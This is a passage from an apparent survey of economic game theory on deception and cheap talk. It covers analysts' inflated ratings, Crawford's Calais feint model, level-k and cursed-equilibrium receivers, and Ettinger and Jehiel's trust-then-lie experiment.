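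Ottaviani and Squintani state the result without a limit on the bias, but it fails when the bias exceeds about a third of the scale. When the bias is 4, a wholly credulous audience would lose 11.7 on average. A strategic audience would ignore the analyst, estimate 5 for every company and lose 8.3.

The ceiling also protects credulous investors slightly. With α = 0.5, they lose 1 on every company below the cutoff but only 0.48 on average above it, because the analyst cannot overstate a 9.7 by a full point. On a scale of 0 to 100 with the same bias, this protection covers a smaller share of companies, and credulous investors' average loss rises from 0.94 to 0.99. Strategic investors gain from the longer scale because the analyst reveals a larger share of it.

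### Can teaching scepticism backfire?

In Ottaviani and Squintani's model, teaching credulous receivers about the sender's motives reduces α, which lowers the cutoff and makes the sender's reports less informative. They argue that reducing the sender's bias has no such side effect, so they suggest cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them.

In one example, an analyst sends a rating to each of ten investors without knowing which five are credulous. The ten investors' losses total 4.8. A course then turns two of the credulous investors into strategic ones, and the analyst adjusts to α = 0.3. The average loss of the two who took the course falls from 0.94 to 0.05, but the other three credulous investors now lose 2.47 each instead of 0.94, and the total rises to 7.7. Halving the bias to 0.25 instead would make everyone better off and reduce the total to 1.2.

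Most of the damage in this example comes from larger lies to the people who remain credulous, which would happen even without a ceiling. The loss of information does much less harm. The five investors who were already strategic lose about 0.03 each from it, and it occurs only because the scale has a top. On a scale of 0 to 100, the cutoff would fall only from 98.8 to 98.2.

The analyst also has to notice the change. If he still believed half of his readers were credulous, he would keep adding 1, nobody would be worse off, and the total would fall to 2.9. He might not notice a course taken by a few people in a large audience, but he would probably hear about a national campaign. Those who take the course must also be able to subtract more once he adjusts, because the right amount to subtract below the cutoff then rises from 1 to 1.67.

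The warning is based on a fixed bias, but scepticism could change that bias. If the analyst could commit to honest ratings and everyone knew it, his loss would be 0.25 whatever the value of α. This is no better than his result when half the investors are credulous, but much better than his loss of 0.56 when α is 0.3. Education could therefore give his employer a motive to separate research from sales, which a firm with many credulous customers lacks. Ottaviani and Squintani's argument is strongest where the sender cannot make such a commitment.

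### Equilibria without inflation

The policy argument also assumes that people play the inflated equilibrium. When α is small enough, Ottaviani and Squintani's interval equilibria can reproduce every outcome of the cheap-talk game, including babbling.

In the three-interval case with α = 0.1, the analyst sends a rating of 0.67, 3 or 7.33, each the midpoint of its interval. Strategic investors estimate the midpoint because it is the correct inference, and credulous investors do so because they believe the rating. Both groups therefore make the same estimates, and their errors average zero. The analyst does not exaggerate on average, and teaching a credulous investor to be sceptical would have no effect.

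The sender would be tempted to rate a very good company 9 instead of 7.33. To deter him, strategic investors must respond to a 9 by lowering their estimate to about 7.15. The expected estimate then stays at 7.33, and the higher rating only spreads the two groups' estimates apart, which he dislikes. It is implausible that strategic investors would treat a rating above 7.33 as slightly bad news, but the equilibrium conditions allow it because nobody ever sends a 9.

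### Adding some honest senders

If a few analysts always report the true quality, investors will sometimes see a 9. When no biased analyst sends that rating, strategic investors have to conclude that the company is worth 9. Ottaviani and Squintani had already considered honest senders in *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* (2002). Kartik explains that including them is useful because every message is then used, so the modeller does not have to choose how receivers would interpret messages that nobody sends. He adds that including them also restricts beliefs in a particular way, replacing the restrictions a modeller would otherwise impose directly.

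Chen's *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (2011) studies a game in which the sender may be honest and the receiver may be credulous. She finds that biased senders exaggerate, strategic receivers discount what they read, and messages cluster. A strategic receiver may even respond to a bolder claim with a milder action.

A scale with only three ratings shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all companies are worth 0, a quarter are worth 1 and a quarter are worth 2. One analyst in five is honest, and the others want estimates 2 points above the truth. Investors are credulous with probability 0.4. In equilibrium every biased analyst gives every company a 2.

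Only honest analysts give a 1, so a strategic investor who sees a 1 values the company at exactly 1. A 2 could come from an honest analyst rating an excellent company or from a biased analyst rating any company. Out of 100 ratings, 80 are 2s from biased analysts and 5 are 2s from honest ones. The companies behind those 85 ratings are worth 0.82 on average, so a strategic investor values a company rated 2 below one rated 1.

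Biased analysts still prefer to report 2 because some investors are credulous. For a worthless company, a biased analyst wants an estimate of 2. If he reports 1, everyone estimates 1 and he loses 1. If he reports 2, credulous investors estimate 2 and strategic ones estimate 0.82, so his expected loss is 0.83. Without credulous investors, he would do better to report 1 and be taken for an honest analyst. Kartik and colleagues describe related work by Blanes, in which some senders may be truthful but every receiver is strategic. There too, the receiver thinks higher claims are less likely to be truthful.

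### What happens when such players become very rare

Honest senders and credulous receivers also help settle which cheap-talk equilibrium to expect. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) let the probabilities of both types shrink towards zero and consider equilibria in which a biased sender's message never falls as the state rises. In the limit, these equilibria satisfy a condition called "no incentive to separate", which means that a sender in the lowest state likes his equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome he would get if the receiver knew the state.

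On the scale from 0 to 10 with b = 0.5, an analyst with a worthless company wants an estimate of 0.5. Being recognized would cost him 0.25. The possible equilibria compare as follows:

| Number of intervals | Estimate for a company worth 0 | Analyst's loss at 0 | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 5.00 | 20.25 | No |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 | No |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | Yes |

Only the most informative equilibrium passes the test, as is always the case when states are equally likely and losses are quadratic. Senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best, so Chen and her co-authors are unconvinced by the usual reason for choosing the most informative one, which is that both sides prefer it before the state is known.

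*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) outlines why babbling, in which every biased analyst sends the same rating, fails. If that rating were below 10, a biased analyst with a perfect company could send a 10, and both credulous and strategic investors would believe him, since otherwise only honest analysts with perfect companies send it. The common rating must therefore be 10. But then only an honest analyst with a worthless company sends a 0, so investors would believe that rating too. A biased analyst with a worthless company would therefore switch to 0, because he prefers that to having strategic investors, who are nearly the whole audience, estimate about 5.

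The result depends on messages never falling as the state rises. Chen and colleagues report that, with squared losses and finitely many states, messages and actions, any cheap-talk equilibrium can be the limit of equilibria that break this condition, so babbling would again be possible.

Chen shows that in the limit biased senders use only the top messages. In the example, the analyst would still distinguish three ranges of quality, but all three ratings would be almost exactly 10. Strategic investors would learn as much as in the best cheap-talk equilibrium and lose 1.59 on average. The rare credulous investor would believe that almost every company rated by a biased analyst was perfect, and would lose about 33.

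## Lying about what one plans to do

The stock analyst lies about a fact to an investor whose interests partly match his own. A general who announces where he will land is talking about his own plan to an enemy who wants him to fail. In standard theory, his announcement has no effect. Crawford showed that it can have one when some players on each side follow fixed habits, and that strategic players protect the credulous if there are enough strategic players on both sides. In the analyst's market, by contrast, credulous investors do worse when there are more strategic investors.

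### The feint at Calais

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army with inflatable tanks in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans kept too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, uses this episode to frame a simple game, though he admits that the real history was much more complex.

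The sender announces "Calais" or "Normandy" in a cheap-talk message. He then chooses where to attack, and the receiver simultaneously chooses where to defend. If she defends the place he attacks, both get zero. Otherwise, he gains a and she loses a if he attacks Calais, and he gains 1 and she loses 1 if he attacks Normandy. Calais is closer to England, so a is more than 1.

Suppose a = 1.4 and everyone is strategic. The receiver ignores the sender's announcement, and both sides randomize. She defends Calais with probability a/(1 + a), or 58 percent, which makes both targets equally attractive to him. Calais is the more valuable target, but he attacks it with probability 1/(1 + a), or 42 percent, because she guards it more heavily. He gains 0.58 on average, and she loses the same amount.

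This solution doesn't explain why the Germans responded to a message that an enemy could easily fake. It also doesn't explain why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and take Calais, which was worth more.

The economists Hendricks and McAfee had already offered an explanation without credulous players. In their model, the attacker divides a fixed force between two sites, and the defender sees a noisy signal of the division. The attacker sometimes puts troops in the wrong place to mislead her, and this sometimes works. Crawford objected that inflatable tanks cost far less than a real diversion of troops. The model also treats the two sites as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why the feint was at Calais. It also assumes that both sides have exactly correct beliefs about a delicate pattern of random choices, in a battle fought only once.

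### Players with fixed habits

Crawford instead assumes that each side may be strategic or may follow one of two simple rules. He derives the rules from level-k reasoning, in which a player starts with a naive picture of the other side and works through a few rounds of best responses.

Truth-tellers are senders who announce Calais and attack it. Some are simply honest, while others expect the receiver to assume the opposite of what they say. Liars announce Normandy and attack Calais because they expect her to believe them. Believers are credulous receivers who defend whichever place the sender names. Inverters are receivers who expect a lie and defend the other place.

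Truth-tellers and liars both attack Calais, the bigger prize. Crawford assumes this choice for the plainly honest, while the others make it because they think they have drawn the defence away. Laboratory behaviour gives this some support. Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, reports data from a similar game without messages, in which one way of winning paid twice as much as the other. Players in the attacker's role would choose each action half the time in equilibrium, but they went for the larger prize 72 percent of the time.

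Strategic players know how common each type is, but they cannot see the type of the person they face. The announcement now influences believers and inverters, who act on the words regardless of what anyone intends. It also gives a strategic receiver information about the sender, since truth-tellers and liars say different things. Even between two strategic players, the game is no longer zero-sum in expectation, because the sender's expected payoff includes gains from believers or inverters he might have met, and those gains do not reduce a strategic receiver's payoff.

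### Why the sender settles for Normandy

Suppose that 40 percent of receivers are believers, 10 percent are inverters and 50 percent are strategic. Among senders, 40 percent are truth-tellers, 30 percent are liars and 30 percent are strategic. In equilibrium strategic receivers defend Calais whatever they hear, which leaves a strategic sender with these options:

| Announcement | Attack | Receivers who leave the target open | Sender's average gain |
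|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and strategic receivers | 0.90 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and strategic receivers | 0.60 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.56 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.14 |

Feinting at Normandy would win the larger prize, but only against receivers who believe it, while feinting at Calais wins the smaller prize against nine out of ten receivers.

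A strategic receiver defends Calais after hearing "Calais" from an enemy because her expected loss is smaller than if she defends Normandy. Out of 100 senders, 70 announce Calais, of whom 40 are truth-tellers who will attack Calais and 30 are strategic senders who will attack Normandy. If she defends Calais, she loses 1 to each strategic sender, an average of 30/70, or 0.43. If she defends Normandy, she loses 1.4 to each truth-teller, an average of 56/70, or 0.80. When she hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar, so she defends Calais and loses nothing.

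The receiver is not credulous. Hearing "Calais" lowers her estimate of the chance of an attack there from 70 percent to 57 percent, because strategic senders say "Calais" too. She could even think Normandy the likelier target and still defend Calais. If half of all senders were strategic, 40 percent were truth-tellers and 10 percent were liars, she would put the chance of an attack on Normandy at 56 percent. Defending Calais would still be better, because she would risk losing only 1 at Normandy, while defending Normandy would risk losing 1.4 at Calais.

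A strategic receiver's beliefs are right on average, but a strategic sender beats her every time they meet. She accepts those losses because avoiding them would mean losing more to other senders. Her average loss over all senders is 0.30, compared with 0.56 for an inverter and 0.72 for a believer. She loses less than the 0.58 she would lose if everyone were strategic, while a believer loses more.

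The strategic sender gains 0.90, a liar 0.56 and a truth-teller 0.14. Neither strategic player has to guess a precise mix of random choices. Crawford notes that both can find their strategies by ruling out clearly worse choices in at most three rounds.

### When Calais is worth the attempt

In his 2019 lecture, Crawford says that strategic senders never attack the more valuable target, Calais, in a sensible equilibrium. He argues that if they did, every sender would attack Calais, and strategic receivers would always defend it. A strategic sender could then announce "Calais", attack Normandy and beat them all.

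This is too strong, because switching to Normandy is not always better. Attacking Normandy wins 1 against both believers and strategic receivers, while attacking Calais wins 1.4 but only against believers. With 10 percent inverters, Normandy yields 0.90, so Calais is the better choice if more than about 64 percent of receivers are believers. Crawford had included this reverse feint in his 2001 analysis. With three believers for every inverter, it is the better choice only if believers make up more than 58 percent of receivers, a condition he thought less realistic.

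A sender facing credulous receivers therefore takes the larger prize, Calais, while one who expects many strategic receivers takes the smaller one. Trying to take Calais from strategic receivers is never worthwhile, because they can always protect it by staying there.

### True announcements that mislead

If inverters outnumber believers, the strategic sender fools more receivers by telling the truth. If we swap the shares of believers and inverters in the example, and also swap those of truth-tellers and liars, he now announces Normandy and attacks there. Inverters defend Calais because they expect a lie, and strategic receivers defend it because losing it would hurt them more than losing Normandy. He again gains 0.90.

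Crawford finds this pattern in Luo Guanzhong's historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can escape along an easy main road or the much harder Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights fires on the Huarong Road and waits there. Cao Cao has read that an army should show force where it is weak, so he takes the fires as a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. Kongming, like the Allies, wins in the less valuable way, since both generals would rather use the main road.

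In fiction, the author gives the characters' reasons, but on D-Day the Germans might have believed the message, or they might have expected a double bluff and inverted it one time too many. The novel and the battle are illustrations chosen because they fit, and neither provides an estimate of the shares of believers and inverters, which the prediction about which port to feint at depends on.

### When strategic players are common

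A strategic receiver who hears "Calais" will defend it, despite the possible feint, only while truth-tellers are common enough to make defending Normandy dangerous. In the example, strategic senders must be less than 1.4 times as common as truth-tellers. Above that ratio, she would defend Normandy instead. The strategic sender would then attack Calais, she would go back to defending it, and no predictable plan would be stable.

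Now suppose that 80 percent of senders are strategic, 10 percent are truth-tellers and 10 percent are liars. Among receivers, 70 percent are strategic, 20 percent are believers and 10 percent are inverters. Strategic players on both sides choose at random, with probabilities that offset the habits of the non-strategic players.

The two targets are equally attractive to the sender only if 42 percent of receivers defend Normandy after either announcement, as in the game without messages. After "Normandy", believers account for 20 of those percentage points and strategic receivers for the other 22. After "Calais", inverters account for 10 and strategic receivers for 32. A strategic sender therefore gains 0.58 whatever he says and wherever he attacks, so he cannot profit from the believers.

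Strategic senders similarly compensate for truth-tellers and liars, who always attack Calais and would otherwise make it too likely a target. If strategic senders use the two announcements equally often, they attack Calais only 27 percent of the time. Across all senders, 42 percent of attacks then go to Calais after either announcement, so the announcement gives no information about the target.

A believer who hears "Calais" defends it and has a 58 percent chance of losing 1. One who hears "Normandy" defends that and has a 42 percent chance of losing 1.4. The average loss is 0.58 either way, the same as a strategic receiver's, so credulity does not make believers worse off. Inverters also lose 0.58 on average, so nobody gains by being strategic. Crawford therefore suggests that strategic and simpler players could coexist in the long run.

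Strategic receivers alone cannot provide this protection. Suppose strategic receivers replace most of the believers facing the first set of senders, of whom only 30 percent were strategic. The strategic senders still announce Calais and attack Normandy, and each remaining believer still loses 0.72. Believers are safe only when strategic senders are also common, because those senders' random choices make the messages uninformative.

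### Why credulous investors get no such protection

For a comparison with the stock analyst, hold the senders at 80 percent strategic, 10 percent truth-tellers and 10 percent liars, keep inverters at 10 percent, and vary the rest of the audience. These are the average losses in Crawford's game with a = 1.4:

| Believers | Strategic receivers | What strategic senders do | Believer's loss | Strategic receiver's loss |
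|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | Announce Normandy, attack Calais | 1.26 | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | Alternate at random between that plan and its reverse | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 70% | Choose both words and target at random | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Strategic receivers do worse as they become more common, just as strategic investors in the analyst's market lose more as credulous ones become rarer. Credulous receivers' losses fall by more than half between the first row and the last, but credulous investors' losses rise. When the analyst rated companies from 0 to 10, cutting the credulous share from 0.5 to 0.2 raised each credulous investor's loss from 0.94 to 5.21.

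Like the investors, the analyst wants them to hold more of a company when it is good, so his report still depends on how good the company is. Strategic investors can subtract his overstatement, but this doesn't help credulous investors. He overstates more as credulous investors become rarer, because only their response restrains him.

The general does not want to inform anyone. A strategic receiver can exploit any regular link between his announcement and his target, so he removes the link when the sender and receiver are both likely to be strategic. Because every receiver hears the same announcement, he cannot hide his plan from strategic receivers and also send believers to the wrong place. Unlike the analyst, he can vary only how often he lies, not the size of the lie, because he has only two ports to name.

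People may also feel differently about the two kinds of lie. *Lying about what you know or about what you do?* describes an experiment in which one of two players knew the return on contributing to a shared project. She could send the other player a message about either the return or her own contribution, which the other player could not see. She contributed more often, and so lied less, when the message was about her contribution, although in theory the subject should make no difference. This suggests that truth-tellers could be more common when people talk about their plans, but the result may not carry over to players whose interests are wholly opposed, as theirs were not.

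### An enemy who addresses voters

The analyst's case and the general's differ in both the subject of the message and the degree of conflict. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-Receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2008) helps to separate these two differences. It puts Crawford's types into a game where an enemy sends a message about a fact and the audience responds by majority vote.

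Landi and Colucci study the videotape that Osama bin Laden released on the weekend before the 2004 US presidential election. They read it as an endorsement of John Kerry against George W. Bush. In their model, only bin Laden knows whether he can soon organize another attack. If he can, voters are better off with Bush and he prefers Kerry. If he can't, the preferences are reversed. The model assumes these preferences, so it cannot show what he actually wanted. Landi and Colucci also concentrate on a close election, in which voters without further information would be indifferent between the candidates.

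When all players are strategic, the message is useless. When other types are present, a strategic sender can get the result he wants in two ways. If more than half of the voters are believers, he lies to them, and if more than half are inverters, he tells them the truth. He can also exploit other senders' reputation for honesty. If more than half of all possible senders are truth-tellers, strategic voters do best to believe the message, so a lie persuades them as well as the believers. This works as long as inverters are a minority. In every equilibrium without random choices, he gets his preferred result whatever the facts are.

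Under majority rule, the outcome depends on whether any one type exceeds one half. With the shares from the first Calais example, the largest group with a fixed habit is 40 percent on either side. Crawford's general could exploit those shares, but a sender who needs a majority cannot. He and the strategic voters choose at random, the message gives voters no usable information, and the expected vote is an even split.

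The message in this game is about a fact, but like the general's announcement, it becomes uninformative when enough players are strategic. So the protection comes from the conflict of interest and does not require a message about plans. Landi and Colucci also consider a sender who sometimes wants what the voters want. If he is more likely to be an enemy than a friend, the conditions for fooling the majority stay the same, although voters benefit when his interests match theirs. If he is more likely to be a friend, there is an equilibrium in which he can credibly tell them which candidate he prefers, whatever the mix of types.

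## Receivers who discount, but by the wrong amount

An analyst who knows that his readers always subtract 2 can add 2 more. But when they first meet, he has to guess their discount while they guess his exaggeration, and either guess may be wrong.

### One step ahead

Level-k reasoning gives these guesses a structure. In Crawford's version for claims about facts, the analyst again wants the investor's estimate to be b above the true profit, x. A level-0 sender reports the truth, m = x, and a level-0 receiver believes it, a = m. A level-1 sender thinks he faces a level-0 receiver, so he reports x + b. A level-1 receiver thinks she faces a level-1 sender, so she subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction and reports x + 2b, and a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b.

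In general, a level-k sender reports x + kb and a level-j receiver subtracts jb. Her estimate is x + kb − jb, so her error is (k − j)b. With b = 1, the errors are:

| Sender | Receiver believes the report (level 0) | Receiver subtracts 1 (level 1) | Receiver subtracts 2 (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports x (level 0) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Reports x + 1 (level 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reports x + 2 (level 2) | +2 | +1 | 0 |

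The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by b. His loss is (k − j − 1)²b², so he does best when he is exactly one level ahead of her, at k = j + 1. A level-2 analyst who meets a believer overshoots. If the profit is 10, she estimates 12, but he wanted 11.

Both players expect to get exactly what they want. The sender thinks he is one level ahead, and the receiver thinks she has matched his level. They cannot both be right unless b is zero. As the first section showed, this sequence of adjustments never settles. Level-k players follow it for a few steps and then stop. Crawford stresses that players above level 0 are rational except that their picture of the other player is too simple. They understand the game and choose the best response to their beliefs.

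Across a population, the average error is b times the gap between the senders' average level and the receivers'. If both sides have the same mix of levels, individual investors still make mistakes, but their mistakes cancel out on average. Investors overestimate profits on average only if analysts think further ahead, on average, than investors do. This is plausible when professionals write for occasional investors, but it does not follow from the model.

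All the errors also shrink as the bias b gets smaller and the players' interests get closer. The same is true in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, although the players here are not in equilibrium. When b is zero, senders at every level tell the truth and receivers at every level believe them.

### When the truth misleads

The negative numbers in the table are cases where the receiver subtracts more than the sender added. If an honest analyst reports a profit of 10, a level-2 investor estimates 8. She loses 4 by this mistake, and an analyst with a bias of 1 loses 9, because he wanted her to estimate 11. When interests are opposed, however, the sender can profit from such distrust, as Kongming did with his fires, and Crawford puts him one level above the general he caught.

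### Why the reasoning starts from literal meaning

The model depends heavily on its starting point, which is the literal meaning of a message. Crawford argues that people work out this meaning first, even when the message comes from an enemy, and only then think about the speaker's motives. He bases this on intuition and what he calls limited evidence.

In games without messages, researchers usually assume that a level-0 player acts at random. If we assumed the same here, a level-0 sender's report would be unrelated to the profit, so a level-1 receiver would ignore it. A level-0 receiver's estimate would be unrelated to the report, so a level-1 sender would have no reason to prefer one number to another. If he then picked at random too, the same would be true at every higher level, and all communication would be babbling.

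With the literal starting point, senders exaggerate in the direction they want to push the receiver, but their reports remain informative. At any level k, the report x + kb rises one for one with the profit x, so a reader who knew k could recover the profit exactly.

Deception can succeed even when no player is at level 0. Crawford (2008), in *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*, notes that estimates usually find few level-0 players, and that level 0 matters mainly as how level-1 players imagine others. For example, an analyst who adds 2 can deceive an investor who subtracts only 1, even if no investor in the market is credulous.

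Crawford also describes a close variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 analyst who thinks half of investors believe him and half subtract b would report x + 1.5b. In 2008 Crawford considered it an open question which version describes people better.

### A discount that is right only on average

Level-k players work out their discount by thinking about the other side. People can also base it on experience and still get it wrong. In Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), *Towards a Theory of Deception*, some players know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each one. They assume that others behave the same way in every situation in the group, which is the simplest view that fits what they know.

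For example, suppose one company in five is a client of the analyst's bank. The analyst wants investors to overestimate a client's profit by 1, and he reports the truth about the other companies. An investor knows which companies are clients, but she has learned only how much analysts overstate profits on average. If she subtracts d from every report, he adds 1 + d to his reports on clients. The average overstatement is then (1 + d)/5, which equals her discount when d = 0.25.

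She therefore subtracts 0.25 from a client's report that overstates by 1.25, and her estimate is too high by 1, as the analyst wants. For the other companies, she subtracts 0.25 from true reports, so her estimates are too low by 0.25. Her discount equals the average exaggeration, so her errors average zero, but it is wrong for every company. The example requires some reports to be true. If analysts without a stake also raised their numbers to offset her discount, no discount would be right even on average.

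Morgan and Stocken's investors also made errors that cancelled out, but they could not tell which analysts were biased, whereas this investor can tell and ignores the information. Ettinger and Jehiel connect such mistakes to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's behaviour depends on the situation. Their example is the belief that people who look you in the eye are honest. This may be true in general, but it may fail when a manipulative person who would gain from your trust looks you in the eye on purpose.

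### Four truths and a lie

Grouping can also let a sender build trust on small matters and exploit it on a large one. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) apply this idea to bargaining in *A Theory of Deception*. In their example, a house seller admits to small faults in the heating, which makes the buyer more likely to believe him when he says someone else wants the house.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, analyse a game in which we can calculate the effect. A sender sends 20 messages, each about a new fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After each message, the receiver chooses a number between 0 and 1, loses the square of its distance from the true value, and then learns that value. The fifth message counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five always tells the truth, and the rest want the receiver's losses to be as large as possible.

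The receiver is coarse, which means that she knows only averages. She knows that dishonest senders lie half the time, but not when, so she treats each of their messages as a coin toss. A coin-tossing liar would tell the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16. After four true messages, she therefore raises the probability that the sender is honest from 20 to 80 percent:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8.

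She puts the chance that the fifth message is false at half of the remaining 20 percent, or 10 percent. Dishonest senders respond by telling the truth four times and lying on the fifth. The table shows the chance of a lie from a sender who has told only the truth so far. Its last column comes from the standard equilibrium, in which all receivers and dishonest senders are strategic and the dishonest senders lie at different times.

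| Message | Coarse receiver's estimate | Actual chance with coarse receivers | Actual chance in the standard equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 10% | 80% | 35% |

The coarse receiver discounts the four small messages too much and the large fifth one far too little. Her number for the fifth is 0.1 away from the message and 0.9 away from the truth, so she loses 5 × 0.81 = 4.05.

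Over the first five messages, the receiver loses 4.41 to a dishonest sender. If he had lied on the first message instead, she would have recognized him as dishonest and chosen 0.5 from then on, losing only 2.36. By telling the truth four times, he gives up 0.75 on the small messages and gains 2.80 on the large one.

Averaged over honest and dishonest senders, she loses 3.61 on these five messages. If she ignored every message and chose 0.5, she would lose 2.25. In Crawford's feint game, only players with fixed habits did worse than they could have guaranteed themselves. This receiver also does worse than she could have guaranteed herself, even though she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the best action given those beliefs.

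Her statistic is nevertheless correct. Once she has caught a sender lying, she chooses 0.5 whatever he says, so he doesn't care how often he lies afterwards. If he lies in nine of his last fifteen messages, his total is ten lies in twenty messages, as she expects. If known liars lied more than half the time overall, she would believe the opposite of what they said, and they would do better to tell the truth more often.

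A strategic receiver knows that the fifth message is the most tempting place to lie, so she becomes more suspicious just when the coarse receiver is most trusting. In the standard equilibrium, a dishonest sender gains about 2.38 no matter which of the first five messages contains his first lie, and he waits until the fifth to lie only about 14 percent of the time.

Ettinger and Jehiel also consider a population in which a quarter of the players on each side are strategic and the rest are coarse. The strategic receivers copy the coarse ones for four messages so that senders don't recognize them, and then choose 0.5 on the fifth. Coarse senders, who don't see that their messages affect later trust, lie at random throughout.

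### Cursed players

In another well-known model, people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin called its solution a cursed equilibrium. As Jehiel (2026) explains in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, a cursed player puts weight χ on the belief that others act the same way whatever they know, and the remaining weight on the others' true strategy. When χ is 0, the solution is a standard equilibrium, and when χ is 1, the player is fully cursed.

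Crawford discusses a betting game that shows the effect. The game has three equally likely states, and a bet goes ahead only if both players accept it. Otherwise each gets 10.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's payoff from the bet | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player's payoff from the bet | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The first player knows only whether the state is C, and the second knows only whether it is A. When the state is not C, the first player might average his payoffs of 25 in A and 5 in B and accept. But the second player refuses in A, where she would get 0, so the bet can go ahead only in B, where he gets 5. He should therefore refuse. She should then realize that he accepts only in C, where she gets 5, and refuse as well, so strategic players never bet.

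A fully cursed first player knows that she accepts half the time when the state is not C, but he treats her acceptance as a coin toss unrelated to the state. He accepts, and so does a fully cursed second player unless she knows that the state is A. Bets therefore go ahead in B and C, and in each of those states one of them gets only 5. A level-1 player who thinks the other bets at random makes the same mistake, so the random starting point is useful here, although it led to babbling when we applied it to messages.

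Cursed receivers are not credulous, however. If a receiver thinks that the sender's words depend too little on the facts, she gives them too little weight. Her estimate in a cheap-talk game is

χ × (average state before the message) + (1 − χ) × (correct inference from the message).

A fully cursed receiver ignores the message. In the first section's example, with b = 0.12, setting χ to 0.5 moves the cut-off between the two messages from 0.26 to 0.34. The investor then holds 0.335 after the low message and 0.585 after the high one, when she should hold 0.17 and 0.67. Her average holding is still 0.50, so the analyst has not pushed it up. Cursedness can explain why people accept bad offers, but it does not by itself explain why inflated claims work.

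### Coarse understanding can help communication

A receiver's misunderstanding of the sender can even make it easier for him to tell the truth. Jehiel reports that he and Frédéric Koessler studied a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which the receiver divides the states into two groups when she interprets messages. In some cases, the sender conveys more information to her than he would to a strategic receiver.

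We can see why by raising the analyst's bias to 0.3, large enough that a strategic investor would ignore him. Suppose the investor knows only how often each message comes from companies in the lower and upper halves of the scale. In one equilibrium, the analyst says "low" when x is below 0.087 and "high" otherwise.

Since "low" only comes from the lower half, she estimates 0.25, although the companies reported as "low" are worth 0.043 on average. After "high", she estimates 0.524. At x = 0.087 the analyst's ideal is 0.387, halfway between her two estimates, so he will follow this plan. He is willing to report bad news because she reacts to it less strongly than she should. Her average loss is 0.068, compared with 0.083 if she ignored him.

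In Jeanne Hagenbach and Koessler's model, it is the sender who has a coarse understanding of language. In an analogy-based equilibrium, a sender who groups several words together expects the same average response to each of them. An analyst who groups "buy" and "strong buy" together would see no advantage in the stronger phrase, so he would not be tempted to exaggerate by using it. Jehiel also mentions a model by Eliaz and colleagues in which the sender can choose how the receiver groups situations, giving him another way to influence her.

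### First encounters and lasting outcomes

When the bias is above zero and the scale has no limits, no pair of levels in the level-k model is an equilibrium, because at least one player would change level after learning the other's. Crawford uses the model for first responses to an unfamiliar game. He remarks that even very simple organisms can learn to play an equilibrium with enough repetition under unchanged conditions. The level-k model does not describe how players learn or which equilibrium they reach.

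Players' first responses can still affect the outcome. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio in which groups of seven repeatedly chose efforts from 1 to 14, and each person's pay depended on her own choice and the group's median. Everyone choosing 3 and everyone choosing 12 were both equilibria. Groups whose first median was 7 or lower converged almost perfectly to 3, and groups that started at 8 or higher converged to 12. Cheap talk also has several equilibria, so people's first guesses about exaggeration might influence whether they end up with informative messages or babbling.

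Analogy-based equilibria are meant to describe behaviour after learning has settled. Jehiel imagines a stream of new players who each play once. They receive statistics about earlier play, respond as well as they can, and add their own behaviour to the data. In equilibrium, the new data match the old statistics. The coarse receiver would therefore still trust the fifth message after seeing more games summarized in the same way. To correct her mistake, she would need the lie rate for that message alone.

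A fully cursed equilibrium is an analogy-based equilibrium in which players group together all the situations they cannot tell apart, so it can last for the same reason. Whether it lasts also depends on what records the players keep. If the first player in the betting game recorded what he earned from accepted bets when the state was not C, he would find that he got 5 every time.

Jehiel is less convinced by intermediate values of χ, where a partly cursed player's belief mixes the other player's true strategy with its average. The equilibrium predicts that her mistake will last but doesn't explain how she came to make it. If she knows the true strategy, she could respond to it correctly, and if she knows only the average, it is unclear how she would arrive at the mixture.

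Ettinger and Jehiel designed their theory for receivers who have not yet been deceived in this way. A receiver who has been fooled once by a lie on the fifth message has learned something she could not have learned from the overall lie rate. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that the trick can still last because experienced receivers keep being replaced by new ones, who start with only the overall statistics.

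## Evidence that people are credulous receivers

In laboratory versions of the analyst's problem, messages usually carry more information than cheap-talk theory allows, which economists call overcommunication. Credulous receivers could explain this, but so could senders who dislike lying, because their messages would be more informative and strategic receivers would be right to listen to them. The receivers' choices help separate the two explanations. Strategic receivers should respond to each message with the average of the states that lead senders to send it. If some receivers are credulous, the average response will be closer to the literal message than that.

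### A game in which talk should fail

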